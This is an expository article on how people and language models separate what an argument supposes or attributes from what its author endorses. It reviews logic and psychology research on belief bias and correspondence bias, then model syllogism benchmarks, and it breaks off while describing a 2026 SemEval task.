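# Do language models separate what an argument assumes from what its author endorses?

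## Assuming, reporting and endorsing a claim

An argument usually contains claims that its author does not hold. Writers assume things to see where they lead, and they describe opponents' views in order to reject them. Anyone who summarizes, quotes or builds on an argument has to know which claims the author puts forward as true. People now give much of this work to language models, but a fluent summary doesn't show that the model distinguished those claims from the rest.

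Four sentences are enough to show the difficulty. Smith is a fiction, and so are the two cities:

> Suppose a minimum wage rise costs no jobs. Smith holds that the rise would then cut poverty. If Smith is right, the rise pays for itself. But the first step fails, because hours worked fell in two cities.

A claim's status is whether the author asserts, supposes, hedges or denies it, or attributes it to someone else. The passage contains six claims.

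| Claim | What the author does with it |
|---|---|
| A minimum wage rise costs no jobs | Supposes it at the start, denies it at the end |
| If a rise costs no jobs, it cuts poverty | Attributes it to Smith |
| Smith is right | Supposes it, as the antecedent (the "if" part) of a conditional |
| If Smith is right, the rise pays for itself | Asserts it |
| The rise pays for itself | Neither asserts nor denies it; it is only the consequent (the "then" part) |
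| Hours worked fell in two cities | Asserts it, as evidence |

The author hedges nothing here. A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens commitment, and "hours worked may have fallen" would contain one.

To endorse a claim is to present it as true in one's own voice. This author endorses the conditional "if Smith is right, the rise pays for itself", but not its consequent, that the rise pays for itself. The conditional means only that anyone who accepts Smith's view must also accept the consequent. (Strictly, the opening "suppose" still applies here, so the full claim is "if a rise costs no jobs and Smith is right, it pays for itself", which is also a conditional.) The author also does not claim that the rise fails to pay for itself. It might pay for itself for reasons unrelated to Smith.

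A faithful summary would read, "The author rejects the assumption that a minimum wage rise costs no jobs, because hours worked fell in two cities. If the assumption held, and Smith were right that poverty would then fall, the rise would pay for itself." An unfaithful summary would read, "The author argues that a minimum wage rise would cut poverty and pay for itself, although hours worked fell in two cities." The second summary contains an endorsement error, which means reporting a supposed or attributed claim as the author's own view. It presents the author as supporting a policy that the author never supports in the passage. A check for invented facts would miss this error because nearly every phrase in the summary comes from the passage.

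Models make a similar error in practice. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), a study of how models answer questions about documents, found that the models typically erred by overinterpreting the text rather than by inventing facts or numbers. One form of this was stating as fact a claim that the document attributed to somebody. Even when a model kept a phrase like "is seen as", it left out whose view it was. An endorsement error also drops the attribution, but goes further by assigning the claim to the author.

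### Content and force

The German logician Gottlob Frege drew the distinction that explains the table, between a claim's content, which is what it represents as being so, and the force with which a speaker puts that content forward. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* entry, "Is the door shut?", "Shut the door!" and "The door is shut" have the same content but differ in force, since the first is a question, the second an order and the third an assertion. The encyclopedia's *Assertion* entry applies the distinction to conditionals. Someone who asserts "If it is raining, there will be umbrella salesmen in the street" says the words "it is raining" without asserting them, and leaves open whether they believe it is raining.

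In *Assertion*, the British philosopher Geach (1965) gave the name "the Frege point" to the idea that a proposition can occur "now asserted, now unasserted" and remain the same proposition. Ordinary reasoning depends on this. Take the argument "If Smith is right, the rise pays for itself; Smith is right; so the rise pays for itself." "Smith is right" is unasserted in the first premise and asserted in the second. If asserting it changed its content, the two premises would no longer connect, and nobody could draw a conclusion from a conditional. Gilbert Ryle, an Oxford philosopher, had held that the clauses of a conditional cannot be statements because nobody is stating them; they are only specifications for possible statements. Geach answered that the puzzle comes from the word "statement" and goes away once we recognize that a speaker can put a proposition forward for consideration without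 stating it.

The words "the rise pays for itself" don't show whether the author believes them. Adding "it is true that" does not help, because an author can also write "if it is true that the rise pays for itself". Geach thought that ordinary language had no regular sign of assertion, apart from a few special expressions. "If" can go in front of almost any sentence without changing the rest, so a listener who misses that word hears an assertion. Print offers a weaker clue, since readers of nonfiction may presume that the author asserts a sentence that stands by itself between full stops. Geach added that various things can upset this presumption, and supposition is one of them.

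### Supposition and discharge

A supposition is a claim that an author treats as true for the length of an argument, whether or not the author believes it. It can make a later sentence conditional, as "if" does within a single sentence. Carter, in *A Suppositional Theory of Conditionals*, gives the example "Suppose that the butler did it. Then…" and notes that a single conditional would communicate the same information. The speaker does not assert what follows "Then", even though it is a separate sentence.

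Logicians worked out exact rules for reasoning from a supposition in the 1930s. Jan Łukasiewicz had raised the problem in 1926, when he remarked that mathematicians make a supposition and reason from it, rather than proving things the way the formal logic of the day prescribed. In 1934, Gerhard Gentzen and Stanisław Jaśkowski independently published systems, now known as natural deduction, that captured this practice. In Jaśkowski's version, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Natural Deduction Systems in Logic* (2021) describes it, the reasoner draws a box around a supposition and everything that follows from it. The step that closes the box, called discharge, leaves either a conditional or the rejection of the supposition, depending on the kind of proof.

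A conditional proof leaves a conditional:

1. Any rise that costs no jobs cuts poverty. (premise)
2. Suppose this rise costs no jobs. (the box opens)
3. Then this rise cuts poverty. (from lines 1 and 2)
4. So if this rise costs no jobs, it cuts poverty. (the box closes)

The conclusion no longer depends on the supposition, and would hold even if the rise cost thousands of jobs. It still depends on the premise, which in the running example is Smith's, so an author who only reports Smith's view has not endorsed line 4 either.

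A reductio leaves a rejection:

1. Hours worked fell, and they fall only when a rise costs jobs. (premise)
2. Suppose this rise costs no jobs. (the box opens)
3. Then hours worked did not fall, which contradicts line 1.
4. So this rise costs jobs. (the box closes)

Here the author makes the supposition in order to reject it, so anyone who quotes line 2 as the author's opinion reverses the author's position. In Jaśkowski's system, once a box has closed, no line inside it can justify a line outside. An endorsement error about a supposition breaks this rule by treating a line inside the box as if the author had asserted it outside.

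Discharging a supposition is also different from retracting a claim. Kürbis (2023), in *Supposition*, contrasts Frege, who asserted his Basic Law V as an axiom and later had to retract it, with Descartes, who supposed that an evil spirit was deceiving him, to see what would survive the supposition. Descartes had nothing to retract, because he had never asserted that he was being deceived. So a summary that reads "the author claims that a rise costs no jobs, but later concedes that hours fell" is also wrong, because it describes a change of mind that never took place.

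Kürbis also distinguishes making a supposition from reporting one. One can infer q from the suppositions that p and that if p then q. But q does not follow from the reports "it is assumed that p" and "it is assumed that if p then q", since people can assume falsehoods. A summary consists of reports, so it has to keep "the author supposes that" in some form rather than repeat only the words that came after "suppose".

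### True, valid, whose, and how firmly

Readers ask four things about a claim in an argument, and it is easy to answer one of them while meaning to answer another.

Whether a minimum wage rise costs jobs is a question about labour markets, so a close reading of the passage will not settle it. Whether a conclusion follows is a question of validity. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, whether or not the premises are actually true. The reductio above is valid. The original passage, as written, is not, because hours can fall while every worker keeps a job. It needs the extra premise in line 1 of the reductio ("they fall only when a rise costs jobs"), which an economist might well reject. But the economist can think the argument poor and still report correctly that its author rejects the supposition. People do confuse these questions, for example when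 they judge an argument valid because its conclusion is believable, a habit psychologists call belief bias.

Linguists have built annotation schemes for attribution, which records who holds a claim. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) explains that one such scheme, FactBank, marks the source that presents each event as factual. An attribution can name the right person and still get the claim wrong. In the passage, Smith holds that a rise without job losses would cut poverty, but not that a rise would cut poverty whatever happens to jobs. Nobody in the passage says that Smith expects a rise to pay for itself.

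Speakers also commit to claims more or less firmly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on speech acts ranks asserting, conjecturing and guessing from most to least committed, based on what an audience may demand. If someone asserts a claim, the audience may ask "How do you know that?", and the speaker should withdraw the claim if they can't answer adequately. Someone who conjectures owes some reason, but not a full justification. Someone who guesses owes no reason, but is still right or wrong depending on the facts. A summary that changes "Smith suspects" to "Smith has shown" attributes the right claim to the right person but overstates Smith's commitment to it.

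### The words that mark status

English has many words and phrases that mark a claim as assumed or reported. "Suppose", "assume", "let" and "if" introduce suppositions, while "according to", "holds" and "believes" attribute a claim to someone. "One might object" attributes a claim to an objector who may not exist, and only the following sentences show whether the author answers the objection or concedes it.

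A small change of verb can change whether an author endorses a claim or only reports it. Geach contrasts "maintained" with "pointed out". An author who writes "Smith maintained that poverty would fall" only reports Smith's view, while one who writes "Smith pointed out that poverty would fall" also endorses it. "Smith is under the illusion that poverty would fall" commits the author to denying that it would. Such commitments remain even after "if", so an author who writes "If Smith is under the illusion that poverty would fall" still denies that it would. An author can also endorse the antecedent of a conditional by adding a parenthesis, as in "if, as is the case, the globe is warming".

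Grammar misleads in other ways. A rhetorical question can have the force of an assertion, and an ironic remark usually means the opposite of what it says. The American philosopher Donald Davidson argued that no marker could guarantee that a speaker is asserting something, because actors and jokers would use it too. Looking for particular words therefore helps to identify what an author asserts, but doesn't settle every case.

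The marker can also be far from the claim. In an essay-length version of the running example, the first paragraph opens with "Suppose a minimum wage rise costs no jobs." The next three paragraphs discuss household incomes, benefit payments and tax receipts in flat declarative sentences such as "Benefit payments fall" and "Tax receipts rise." The fifth begins "But the first step fails." Nothing in the middle paragraphs shows that the author is still supposing, so by Geach's presumption each sentence there looks like an assertion, and a reader who sees only an excerpt cannot tell whether it is one. Someone reading the whole essay has to remember the "suppose" through three paragraphs and then recognise that "the first step" refers to the opening supposition.

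### What a language model brings to the text

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next, which it has learned to do from a very large body of text. Training also leaves factual knowledge in the model's weights (its internal numerical settings), so when a text contradicts this knowledge, the model's answer may follow either one. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, reports that models often ignore the text supplied to them because of such contradictions. Suppositions and opponents' views are likely to contain claims that contradict a model's training.

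Status markers affect whether a model's answers follow the text or its prior knowledge. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) took 3,462 facts, replaced each with a falsehood such as "the capital of France is London", and worded every falsehood in 19 ways. They asked models yes-or-no questions about both the true answer and the false one, and kept only the facts that a model had got right without the misleading text. Across 16 open-weight models of up to 30 billion parameters, suppositions and appeals to authority shifted answers towards the text more than a random ranking of the wordings would predict. Counterfactuals, weakly hedged claims and reports of someone else's belief ("My brother believes the capital of France is London") did so less.

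That is encouraging for belief reports, since a brother's opinion is weak evidence about which city is the capital. But it is only indirect evidence about endorsement, because Du and colleagues asked about the world ("Is London the capital of France?") and not about what the speaker believed. They also used single template sentences, and Augenstein warns that synthetic tests exaggerate the effect of conflicts that are rare in the documents models retrieve. The results for supposition are the hardest to interpret. After "Suppose London is the capital of France", a model may answer "yes" because it is reasoning correctly within the supposition, or because it has ignored the word "suppose" and taken the rest as fact.

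## How belief affects human readers of arguments

Human readers make two mistakes that researchers now look for in language models. One is belief bias, or judging an argument's validity by how believable its conclusion is. The other is correspondence bias, or inferring that writers believe what they argue even when somebody else assigned them the position. Some studies give models the kind of logic problems that reveal belief bias in people, and others test whether writing an essay for an assigned side moves a model towards that side.

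### Accepting a conclusion because it is believable

Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, set the pattern for most later experiments on belief bias. They gave 24 undergraduates at Plymouth Polytechnic short passages written like news articles, each containing two premises. They told the students to assume that everything in the passage was true and asked whether a given conclusion followed.

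Each student solved four problems, one of each type in the table below. The types differed in whether the conclusion followed and whether it was believable. A separate group of 32 people rated believability. The examples use "cheap" where the originals have "inexpensive".

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. So some addictive things are not cigarettes. (92% accepted) | No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. So some cigarettes are not addictive. (46% accepted) |
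| Invalid | No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. So some addictive things are not cigarettes. (92% accepted) | No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. So some cigarettes are not addictive. (8% accepted) |

The argument at the bottom left is invalid, but its conclusion is obviously true in the real world, and 22 of the 24 students accepted it. To see that it is invalid, imagine a world where expensive cigarettes are the only addictive things and cheap cigarettes are harmless. Both premises are true in that world, but the conclusion is false because every addictive thing is a cigarette.

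Three numbers summarize the table:

- The effect of logic is the average acceptance of valid arguments minus that of invalid ones: (92 + 46)/2 − (92 + 8)/2 = 19 percentage points.
- The effect of belief is the average acceptance of believable conclusions minus that of unbelievable ones: (92 + 92)/2 − (46 + 8)/2 = 65 points.
- The interaction is the effect of logic on believable conclusions minus its effect on unbelievable ones: (92 − 92) − (46 − 8) = −38 points.

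So belief mattered more than three times as much as validity. And validity made a difference only when the conclusion was hard to believe.

Those figures are rough because they come from 24 students who each gave one answer per cell. Evans and his co-authors ran two more experiments, with 64 and 32 students, and the results were less lopsided. Across all three experiments, students accepted about 89% of valid arguments with believable conclusions and 56% of those with unbelievable ones. For invalid arguments, the rates were 71% and 10%. Believability changed acceptance by 47 points on average and validity changed it by 32, so people were clearly doing some reasoning. The bias was just as large when students saw only the premises, without the surrounding article. It also persisted when the instructions stressed that they should answer "yes" if, and only if, the conclusion followed from the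 passage.

Some of the students thought aloud as they worked. About a quarter of the time they reasoned from the premises to the conclusion, and belief then influenced their answers less. On valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, students who reasoned this way gave the answer that matched their beliefs 30% of the time, compared with 70% for those who talked only about the conclusion.

Political arguments matter more to most people than a logic puzzle about cigarettes, and they are closer to what people ask models to summarize. *Political ideology and environmentalism impair logical reasoning* (2023) found that people's political ideology similarly affected their judgments of syllogisms with political content, but not of politically irrelevant ones. The effect appeared again in a preregistered study, and paying people for accuracy did not reduce it.

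Outside the laboratory, an absurd conclusion is a good reason to doubt a premise. Cruz, Hayes and colleagues, in *What remains of "belief bias" once we generalise logic to probabilities?*, point out that theories which extend logic to uncertain premises don't need to set logic against belief. This is a fair defence of ordinary readers who let belief influence their judgement, but it does little to defend the Plymouth students, because the experimenters had told them to take the premises as true.

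### Worse reasoning, or a lower bar?

Researchers have argued far more about the interaction than about the bias itself. Newstead, Pollard and colleagues compare two explanations in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*. On the "selective scrutiny" account, people accept a conclusion they like and check the logic only when they dislike it. On the "misinterpreted necessity" account, they don't fully grasp that a valid conclusion must follow from the premises. The premises of the invalid arguments above neither prove nor contradict the conclusion, and a reader who sees this may feel entitled to rely on belief.

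Evans and his co-authors had doubts about selective scrutiny from the start. If it were right, students thinking aloud should have turned from the conclusion back to the premises much more often when the conclusion was unbelievable. They did so 31% of the time, against 27% for believable conclusions, a difference too small to explain the interaction. The interaction may also have arisen because belief had a stronger effect when conclusions were believable, since raters had put those conclusions near the top of a seven-point scale but the unbelievable ones only about a point below the middle.

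All of these explanations assume that the 38 points measure a difference in how well people reason. In 2010 the psychologists Dube, Rotello and Heit argued that this assumption might be wrong. They used signal detection theory, which researchers also use to study memory and perception. Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018) explain how the theory applies to arguments in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*. Each argument seems to the reader to have a certain strength. Valid arguments seem stronger on average, but some invalid arguments seem stronger than some valid ones. The reader answers "valid" whenever the apparent strength exceeds a threshold called the response criterion.

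Let H (the hit rate) be the proportion of valid arguments that a reader accepts, and F (the false alarm rate) the proportion of invalid ones. The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.50) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Sensitivity, d′, measures how well a reader tells valid arguments from invalid ones, and is zero for a reader who can't tell them apart. The criterion, c, measures reluctance to say "valid". It is negative for a reader who accepts arguments readily.

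Acceptance rates can show an interaction between validity and believability even when a reader's sensitivity never changes. Suppose d′, the measure of sensitivity, is 1 for every kind of argument. When conclusions are unbelievable, the reader accepts 50% of valid arguments and 16% of invalid ones, a difference of 34 points. When conclusions are believable, the same reader uses a more lenient criterion and accepts 98% and 84%, a difference of 14 points. The second difference is 20 points smaller than the first, which suggests that believable conclusions make people reason worse. But z(0.50) − z(0.16) and z(0.98) − z(0.84) are both about 1, so only the criterion changed.

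To test whether this happens with real people, Dube, Rotello and Heit asked participants to rate their confidence from "very sure invalid" to "very sure valid". Counting only the most confident "valid" answers as acceptances gives one pair of F and H, counting the next most confident as well gives another, and so on. These pairs trace a curve when plotted. If believable conclusions damaged reasoning, their curve would be lower than the one for unbelievable conclusions. The points for both lay along a single bowed curve. Subtracting percentages instead assumes a straight line, on which greater leniency raises F and H by the same amount.

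One reply was that the line really is straight when people answer only "valid" or "invalid", as they do in most of this research. Another worry was that averaging the answers of readers with different criteria could create an effect of belief on sensitivity, or hide one. Trippas and colleagues show that if two readers each have a d′ of 1 but different criteria, averaging their answers makes them look like one reader with a d′ of 0.76.

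The original Plymouth figures don't settle the matter either. Putting the first experiment's rates into the formulas gives a sensitivity (d′) of 0 for believable conclusions and about 1.3 for unbelievable ones, and a criterion (c) of −1.4 for believable conclusions and about 0.75 for unbelievable ones. The criterion shifted a great deal, but sensitivity still differed. The pooled rates also show a gap in sensitivity, of roughly 0.7 against 1.4. Those rates are averages over people who each answered very few problems, and averaging in that situation distorts the results.

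A much larger body of data favours Dube, Rotello and Heit. Trippas and colleagues reanalysed the individual answers of 993 people in 22 studies, using a model that allowed for differences between people, studies and forms of syllogism. Sensitivity was 0.62 for believable conclusions and 0.67 for unbelievable ones. The data made a difference of practically zero about seven times as credible as before (a Bayes factor of 7.34). Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2019), in *Belief bias is response bias*, also side with Dube, Rotello and Heit, based on a two-step signal detection model.

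Believability does sometimes affect accuracy. Trippas, Handley and Verde, in *The SDT model of belief bias*, found this effect on complex syllogisms, though not on simple ones. *The neural correlates of belief bias*, which sides with Dube, Rotello and Heit, adds high cognitive ability and unlimited time to the conditions for the effect. This is slightly odd, since these conditions are the most likely to produce real reasoning. Perhaps belief can interfere with reasoning only when people are doing some.

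Another way to control for the criterion is to show people two syllogisms and ask which one is valid. Because they have to pick one, a general readiness to say "valid" can't affect their accuracy. *Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (2014) found no belief bias with this method, except when people could see only one set of premises at a time.

On average, people distinguish valid from invalid arguments about equally well whether or not they believe the conclusion, but they call far more of the believable ones valid. They may accept weaker arguments when they believe the conclusion, or belief may make every argument, good or bad, seem stronger by the same amount. Trippas and colleagues stress that the usual experiment can't separate these explanations, because both predict the same data, so they decline to call the effect a response bias. The evidence therefore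 doesn't show that belief affects only the answer and never the reader's view of the argument. A test that reports only how often a person or model answered correctly can't show that belief changed how many arguments they called valid but not how well they distinguished valid from invalid ones.

### Taking an assigned position for the writer's own

Participants in these experiments were never asked what the author of a passage thought. *The Attribution of Attitudes* (Jones and Harris, 1967) is the classic study of that question. In its first experiment, 51 psychology students at Duke University read a 200-word exam answer about Castro's Cuba and estimated the writer's true attitude. The answer was typed with crossings-out and spelling mistakes, and its arguments were familiar ones of about C+ standard. One version of the exam question, shown above the answer, let the writer choose whether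 to defend or criticize Castro's Cuba, while the others assigned a side.

The students rated how far the writer would agree with ten statements, which produced a score from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly for him).

| | Pro-Castro essay | Anti-Castro essay | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer chose the side | 59.62 | 17.38 | 42.24 |
| Instructor assigned the side | 44.10 | 22.87 | 21.23 |

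The difference in the bottom row fell by half, from about 42 points, when the essay was assigned. It would have stayed the same if readers had ignored the assignment, and fallen to about zero if they had treated an assigned essay as no evidence of its author's view. Readers allowed for the assignment, but too little, since a competent student can write a C+ answer on either side of most questions.

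The averages hide a good deal of disagreement among the ten people who read an assigned pro-Castro essay, whose estimates had more than eight times the variance of any other group's. Jones and Harris thought that some of these readers had based their estimates on the essay and others had disregarded it almost completely. They also wondered whether some had missed the exam question or didn't believe the cover story, so they ran two more experiments with changes to the procedure. Readers in those experiments also tended to base their estimates on the text.

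They also found that when a writer was assigned a side and wrote something equivocal, readers inferred that the writer opposed that side. An assigned text can contain real evidence of its author's views, and readers do notice it.

*Correspondence Bias in the Attribution of Political Attitudes* (Nalipay, 2017) repeated the first experiment with 145 college students in the Philippines, using essays for and against a disputed law on reproductive health. When writers had chosen their side, readers placed those who argued for the law at 53.97 and those who argued against it at 33.31 on the same 10 to 70 range. When the side had been assigned, the ratings were 52.75 and 31.50. Assigning the side made no significant difference, even though the students' answers to a check showed that they had understood it was assigned.

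That looks like a stronger bias than the one at Duke because the difference between the chosen essays is only half as large in the Philippines. The difference between the assigned essays is almost the same in both studies, at about 21 points. The wording of the free-choice question may partly explain the smaller difference. At Duke it said outright that the writer could defend or criticize, while Nalipay's asked for a short essay "regarding" the law. Readers in Nalipay's study may therefore have been less sure that the chosen essays expressed a personal view.

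### What if readers could say "I can't tell"?

Critics have long objected that the experiment forces people into the error. A reader who knows only that an instructor assigned the essay cannot know what the writer thinks, but must still give a rating. Even the midpoint of the scale is a claim about the writer, because it means "the writer is neutral". The psychologist David Funder added in 1987 that people reasonably assume an experimenter gives them an essay because they are supposed to use it.

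*Methodological Errors in Attitude Attribution Paradigm* (Kim and Park, 2018), published in Korean, tested the objection directly with American undergraduates. The essays argued for or against the view that talking face to face is better than email or the phone. Before giving a rating, each reader was asked whether they could correctly judge the writer's actual attitude, and answered yes or no.

Of the 48 readers whose writer had chosen a side, 45 said they could tell the writer's opinion from the essay, but 22 of the 50 who read essays with an assigned side said they could not. So a large minority saw the problem when asked about it. Those who said "no" still had to give a rating, and their ratings did not differ significantly with the essay's side. This gives some support to the critics, although the group was small (25 people) and included three who had read freely chosen essays.

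The bias remained, however. In the assigned condition, 56% of readers said they could judge the writer's attitude correctly. All readers in that condition, taken together, rated writers' attitudes on a seven-point scale at an average of 4.85 for favourable essays and 4.00 for unfavourable ones, compared with 5.44 and 3.00 when the writers had chosen their side. Forcing readers to answer seems to account for part of the classic result, and the rest looks like a real tendency to infer writers' attitudes from assigned essays.

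A second experiment by Kim and Park addresses the distinction between a text and its author more directly. Readers rated separately how far the essay supported the view and how far its writer agreed with it. Asking both questions hints that the answers might differ, but readers of assigned essays still rated the writers' agreement at 5.32 or 3.00, depending on which side the essay took. Their confidence in these judgments was 5.46 out of 7, a little lower than the 6.16 for readers of chosen essays but still fairly high for something they had no good way of knowing.

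Nalipay lists four possible causes of this tendency, which the psychologists Gilbert and Malone proposed in 1995. People may be unaware of the constraint on the writer, or they may underestimate how strongly it affects behaviour. Knowing about the constraint may also change how they see the behaviour, so that an essay assigned as a defence of Castro looks more pro-Castro than it is. Or they may start by assuming that the writer believes the argument and then not correct that assumption enough, because correcting it takes effort.

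Unawareness of the assignment can't be the main cause, since the experimenters told readers about it and, in later studies, checked that they had taken it in. In Kim and Park's separate ratings, readers placed the essay's own position about equally far to one side whether or not the writer had chosen it, which is evidence against the idea that the assignment changes how readers see the essay. Incomplete correction fits the Duke results best, because those readers adjusted their judgements in the right direction but only halfway. It fits the Philippine results less well, because those readers hardly adjusted theirs.

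An assigned essay differs slightly from a supposition. The essayist states everything as if it were their own view, and only the instructions, which are outside the essay, give readers a reason to doubt that. An author who writes "suppose a minimum wage rise eliminates no jobs" puts the warning in the text. Readers might do better with such a warning, or they might forget it three paragraphs later, and we can't tell which from experiments on assigned essays. Those experiments do show that people can know a writer had another reason for arguing something and still credit the writer with believing it.

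Belief bias distorts judgments about whether a conclusion follows from the premises, while correspondence bias distorts judgments about what the author thinks. A reader can show either without the other. Someone convinced that every minimum wage rise destroys jobs may wrongly deny that a conclusion follows from the opposite assumption, but still report correctly that the author made that assumption only for the sake of argument. A debating coach may check each step of a student's speech correctly and still believe that the student supports the side the coach assigned.

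## Judging arguments whose premises the model disbelieves

To report what follows from a supposition, a model must be able to reason from it even when the model's training data contradict it. An author might write, "Any minimum wage rise that eliminates no jobs cuts poverty. Suppose this rise eliminates no jobs." A model whose training data mostly describe job losses should still conclude that, on this supposition, the rise cuts poverty. If it answers that nothing follows because rises do eliminate jobs, it will summarize the argument wrongly, even if it keeps track of every "suppose" and "Smith holds".

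Here, a model disbelieves a claim if it answers "false" when asked about that claim alone. Few studies check this for each model. Most instead use claims that almost any model would reject, such as "all canines are cats".

Most of these studies also use the four types of argument from the Plymouth experiments on belief bias. Valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions matter most for suppositions, because a valid argument with a false conclusion must have at least one false premise. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) give an example in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*: "All canines are cats. All canines are dogs. So some dogs are cats." To call this valid, a model has to reason as if canines were cats. A model makes a different mistake when it accepts an invalid argument because the conclusion is true.

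A content effect is any change in reasoning performance that comes from what an argument is about, with its logical form held fixed. Belief bias is one kind of content effect.

### Early comparisons with people

*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) tested people and five models on three kinds of logic problem. The models were Chinchilla, GPT-3.5 and three versions of Google's PaLM 2. The researchers wrote new problems so that the models could not have seen the answers in training.

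In the easiest problems, people and models chose the ending of a sentence such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then…". The choices were "seas are bigger than puddles", which is true, and "seas are smaller than puddles", which follows from the premise. Both groups did well, and content had no significant effect on either group's accuracy. These problems are the closest of the three to a supposition in an essay, because "if" openly marks the false premise, but they need only one short step of reasoning.

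Syllogisms were harder. Every model was more accurate when logic and belief led to the same answer, mainly because the models, like the people, tended to call an argument valid when its conclusion was believable. The problems that people found difficult also tended to be difficult for the models.

The third task was the Wason selection task, which involves choosing which cards to turn over to test a rule. The rule might be "if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other", and the cards show D, F, 3 and 7. The right choices are D and 7, but many people choose D and 3. People usually do better with a realistic rule, such as one that drinkers must be 21 or older. In this study, realistic rules helped people, but overall they did no better than chance. The models were generally more accurate than the people, and realistic rules helped them even more, though for two of the five models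 the benefit was only marginally significant.

Content had little effect on the one-step problems but a large effect on the harder ones. This suggests that models may struggle with long arguments from a supposition, although none of these problems was longer than a few sentences.

Some model errors have nothing to do with belief. Akinfaderin and Diallo (2026) report in *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* that Eisape and colleagues (2024), who studied syllogisms in the PaLM 2 family, found systematic biases in even the largest models. One was sensitivity to the order of the terms, which is part of an argument's form. To measure a content effect, researchers therefore have to compare arguments of the same form.

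Bertolazzi, Gatt and Bernardi (2024) gave models several conclusions to choose from, and the models favoured plausible ones whether or not they followed from the premises. Bertolazzi and colleagues later described the study's remedy as fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) with syllogisms made of invented words. Nobody has beliefs about invented words, so a model can learn only from the syllogism's form. Prompting takes less work because it changes only the instructions, but later studies found it less dependable.

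### Models from 2025

The best models of 2025 made almost no mistakes on ordinary syllogisms. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, tested 14 models on 40 syllogisms and three variants of each. One variant used nonsense words, one reversed the premises and one did both. For each of the 160 items they recorded separately whether the argument was valid and whether its conclusion was believable.

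Bias here means accuracy on items where logic and belief agree minus accuracy on items where they conflict. Twelve of the 14 models had a positive bias, and the average was 10.8 percentage points. The table gives a selection of the results.

| Model | Accuracy | Valid arguments accepted | Bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 99.1% | +0.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.5% | 99.0% | +0.8 |
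| DeepSeek V3.1 | 95.8% | 91.6% | +7.9 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 72.7% | 42.8% | +28.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.8% | 46.7% | +31.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 59.2% | 16.2% | +46.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.4% | 93.1% | −13.7 |

The bias figures for the most accurate models are convincing, since a model that gets nearly everything right can show little bias. The bias figure of 46.9 is much less convincing. Poddar and colleagues counted nonsense conclusions as unbelievable, which made 122 of the 160 items unbelievable. Their totals imply that 64 of the 82 items where logic and belief "agree" are invalid, against only 20 of the 78 where they conflict. A model that always answered "invalid" would therefore get 78% of the first group right and 26% of the second, for a bias of 52 points.

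Llama 3.2 3B came close to doing that. It accepted 16% of the valid arguments and, judging by its other scores, about 2% of the invalid ones. If it had accepted them at those rates regardless of believability, its bias would still have been about 43 points. The same calculation for Qwen3-Next Thinking gives about 30, slightly more than the 28 observed. So most of the bias at the bottom of the table probably reflects a general tendency to answer "invalid". Gemma tends to answer "valid", which helps explain its negative figure.

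Poddar and colleagues also conclude that the top models struggle to judge plausibility, because the models' answers match the believability labels only about 52% of the time. But the researchers asked the models only whether the conclusion followed. A model that judged validity correctly on every item would match those labels on 82 of the 160 items, or 51%.

Bertolazzi and colleagues (2025) show more clearly how models handle disbelieved premises, because they report accuracy separately for all four combinations. They built 1,280 syllogisms from ten sets of related terms, such as labradors, dogs and canines. They tested ten models twice, once answering immediately and once writing out their reasoning first (chain of thought). The table shows accuracy for two of the models.

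| | Qwen2.5-32B, at once | Qwen2.5-32B, after reasoning | Qwen3-14B, at once | Qwen3-14B, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, plausible conclusion | 100.0% | 98.7% | 97.3% | 95.3% |
| Valid, implausible conclusion | 60.9% | 93.1% | 60.9% | 92.5% |
| Invalid, plausible conclusion | 67.5% | 86.6% | 90.8% | 99.1% |
| Invalid, implausible conclusion | 98.0% | 100.0% | 97.1% | 99.9% |

The second row shows the results for valid arguments with disbelieved premises. Both models rejected about four in ten of these arguments when they had to answer at once, and fewer than one in ten after reasoning. Much of the error seems to come from answering without reasoning first, so it may also occur when a model writes a summary straight off.

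Qwen2.5-32B also accepted 32.5% of invalid arguments when the conclusion was plausible, compared with 2% when it was not. The model would produce this pattern if it were more willing to call any argument valid when the conclusion was plausible. Such a shift in the response criterion is the explanation that fits most of the human data. The model may also have been worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones.

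Poddar and colleagues found that chain-of-thought prompting made no significant difference. They told the models to think step by step but also to respond with exactly one word, which may have left some models little room to reason. Adding four worked examples to the prompt slightly lowered average accuracy, from 82.7% to 79.1%.

Syllogisms are about categories, but most arguments from a supposition rely on "if", "or" and "not". Propositional logic, which deals with whole sentences, gives the rules for these words. An example is "If this rise costs no jobs, it cuts poverty; it costs no jobs; so it cuts poverty". Bertolazzi and colleagues report that *If Pigs Could Fly* (Balappanawar and colleagues, 2025) found content effects across a range of propositional rules. The effect is therefore not limited to syllogisms.

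### A competition on form and content

In January 2026, researchers entered their systems in Task 11 of SemEval, a long-running series of language-processing competitions. The task was designed to reduce content effects. The organizers supplied 960 English syllogisms for training. One has the premises that no fish are mammals and some canines are not fish, and the conclusion that every canine is a mammal. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow from the premises, so the correct answer is "invalid".

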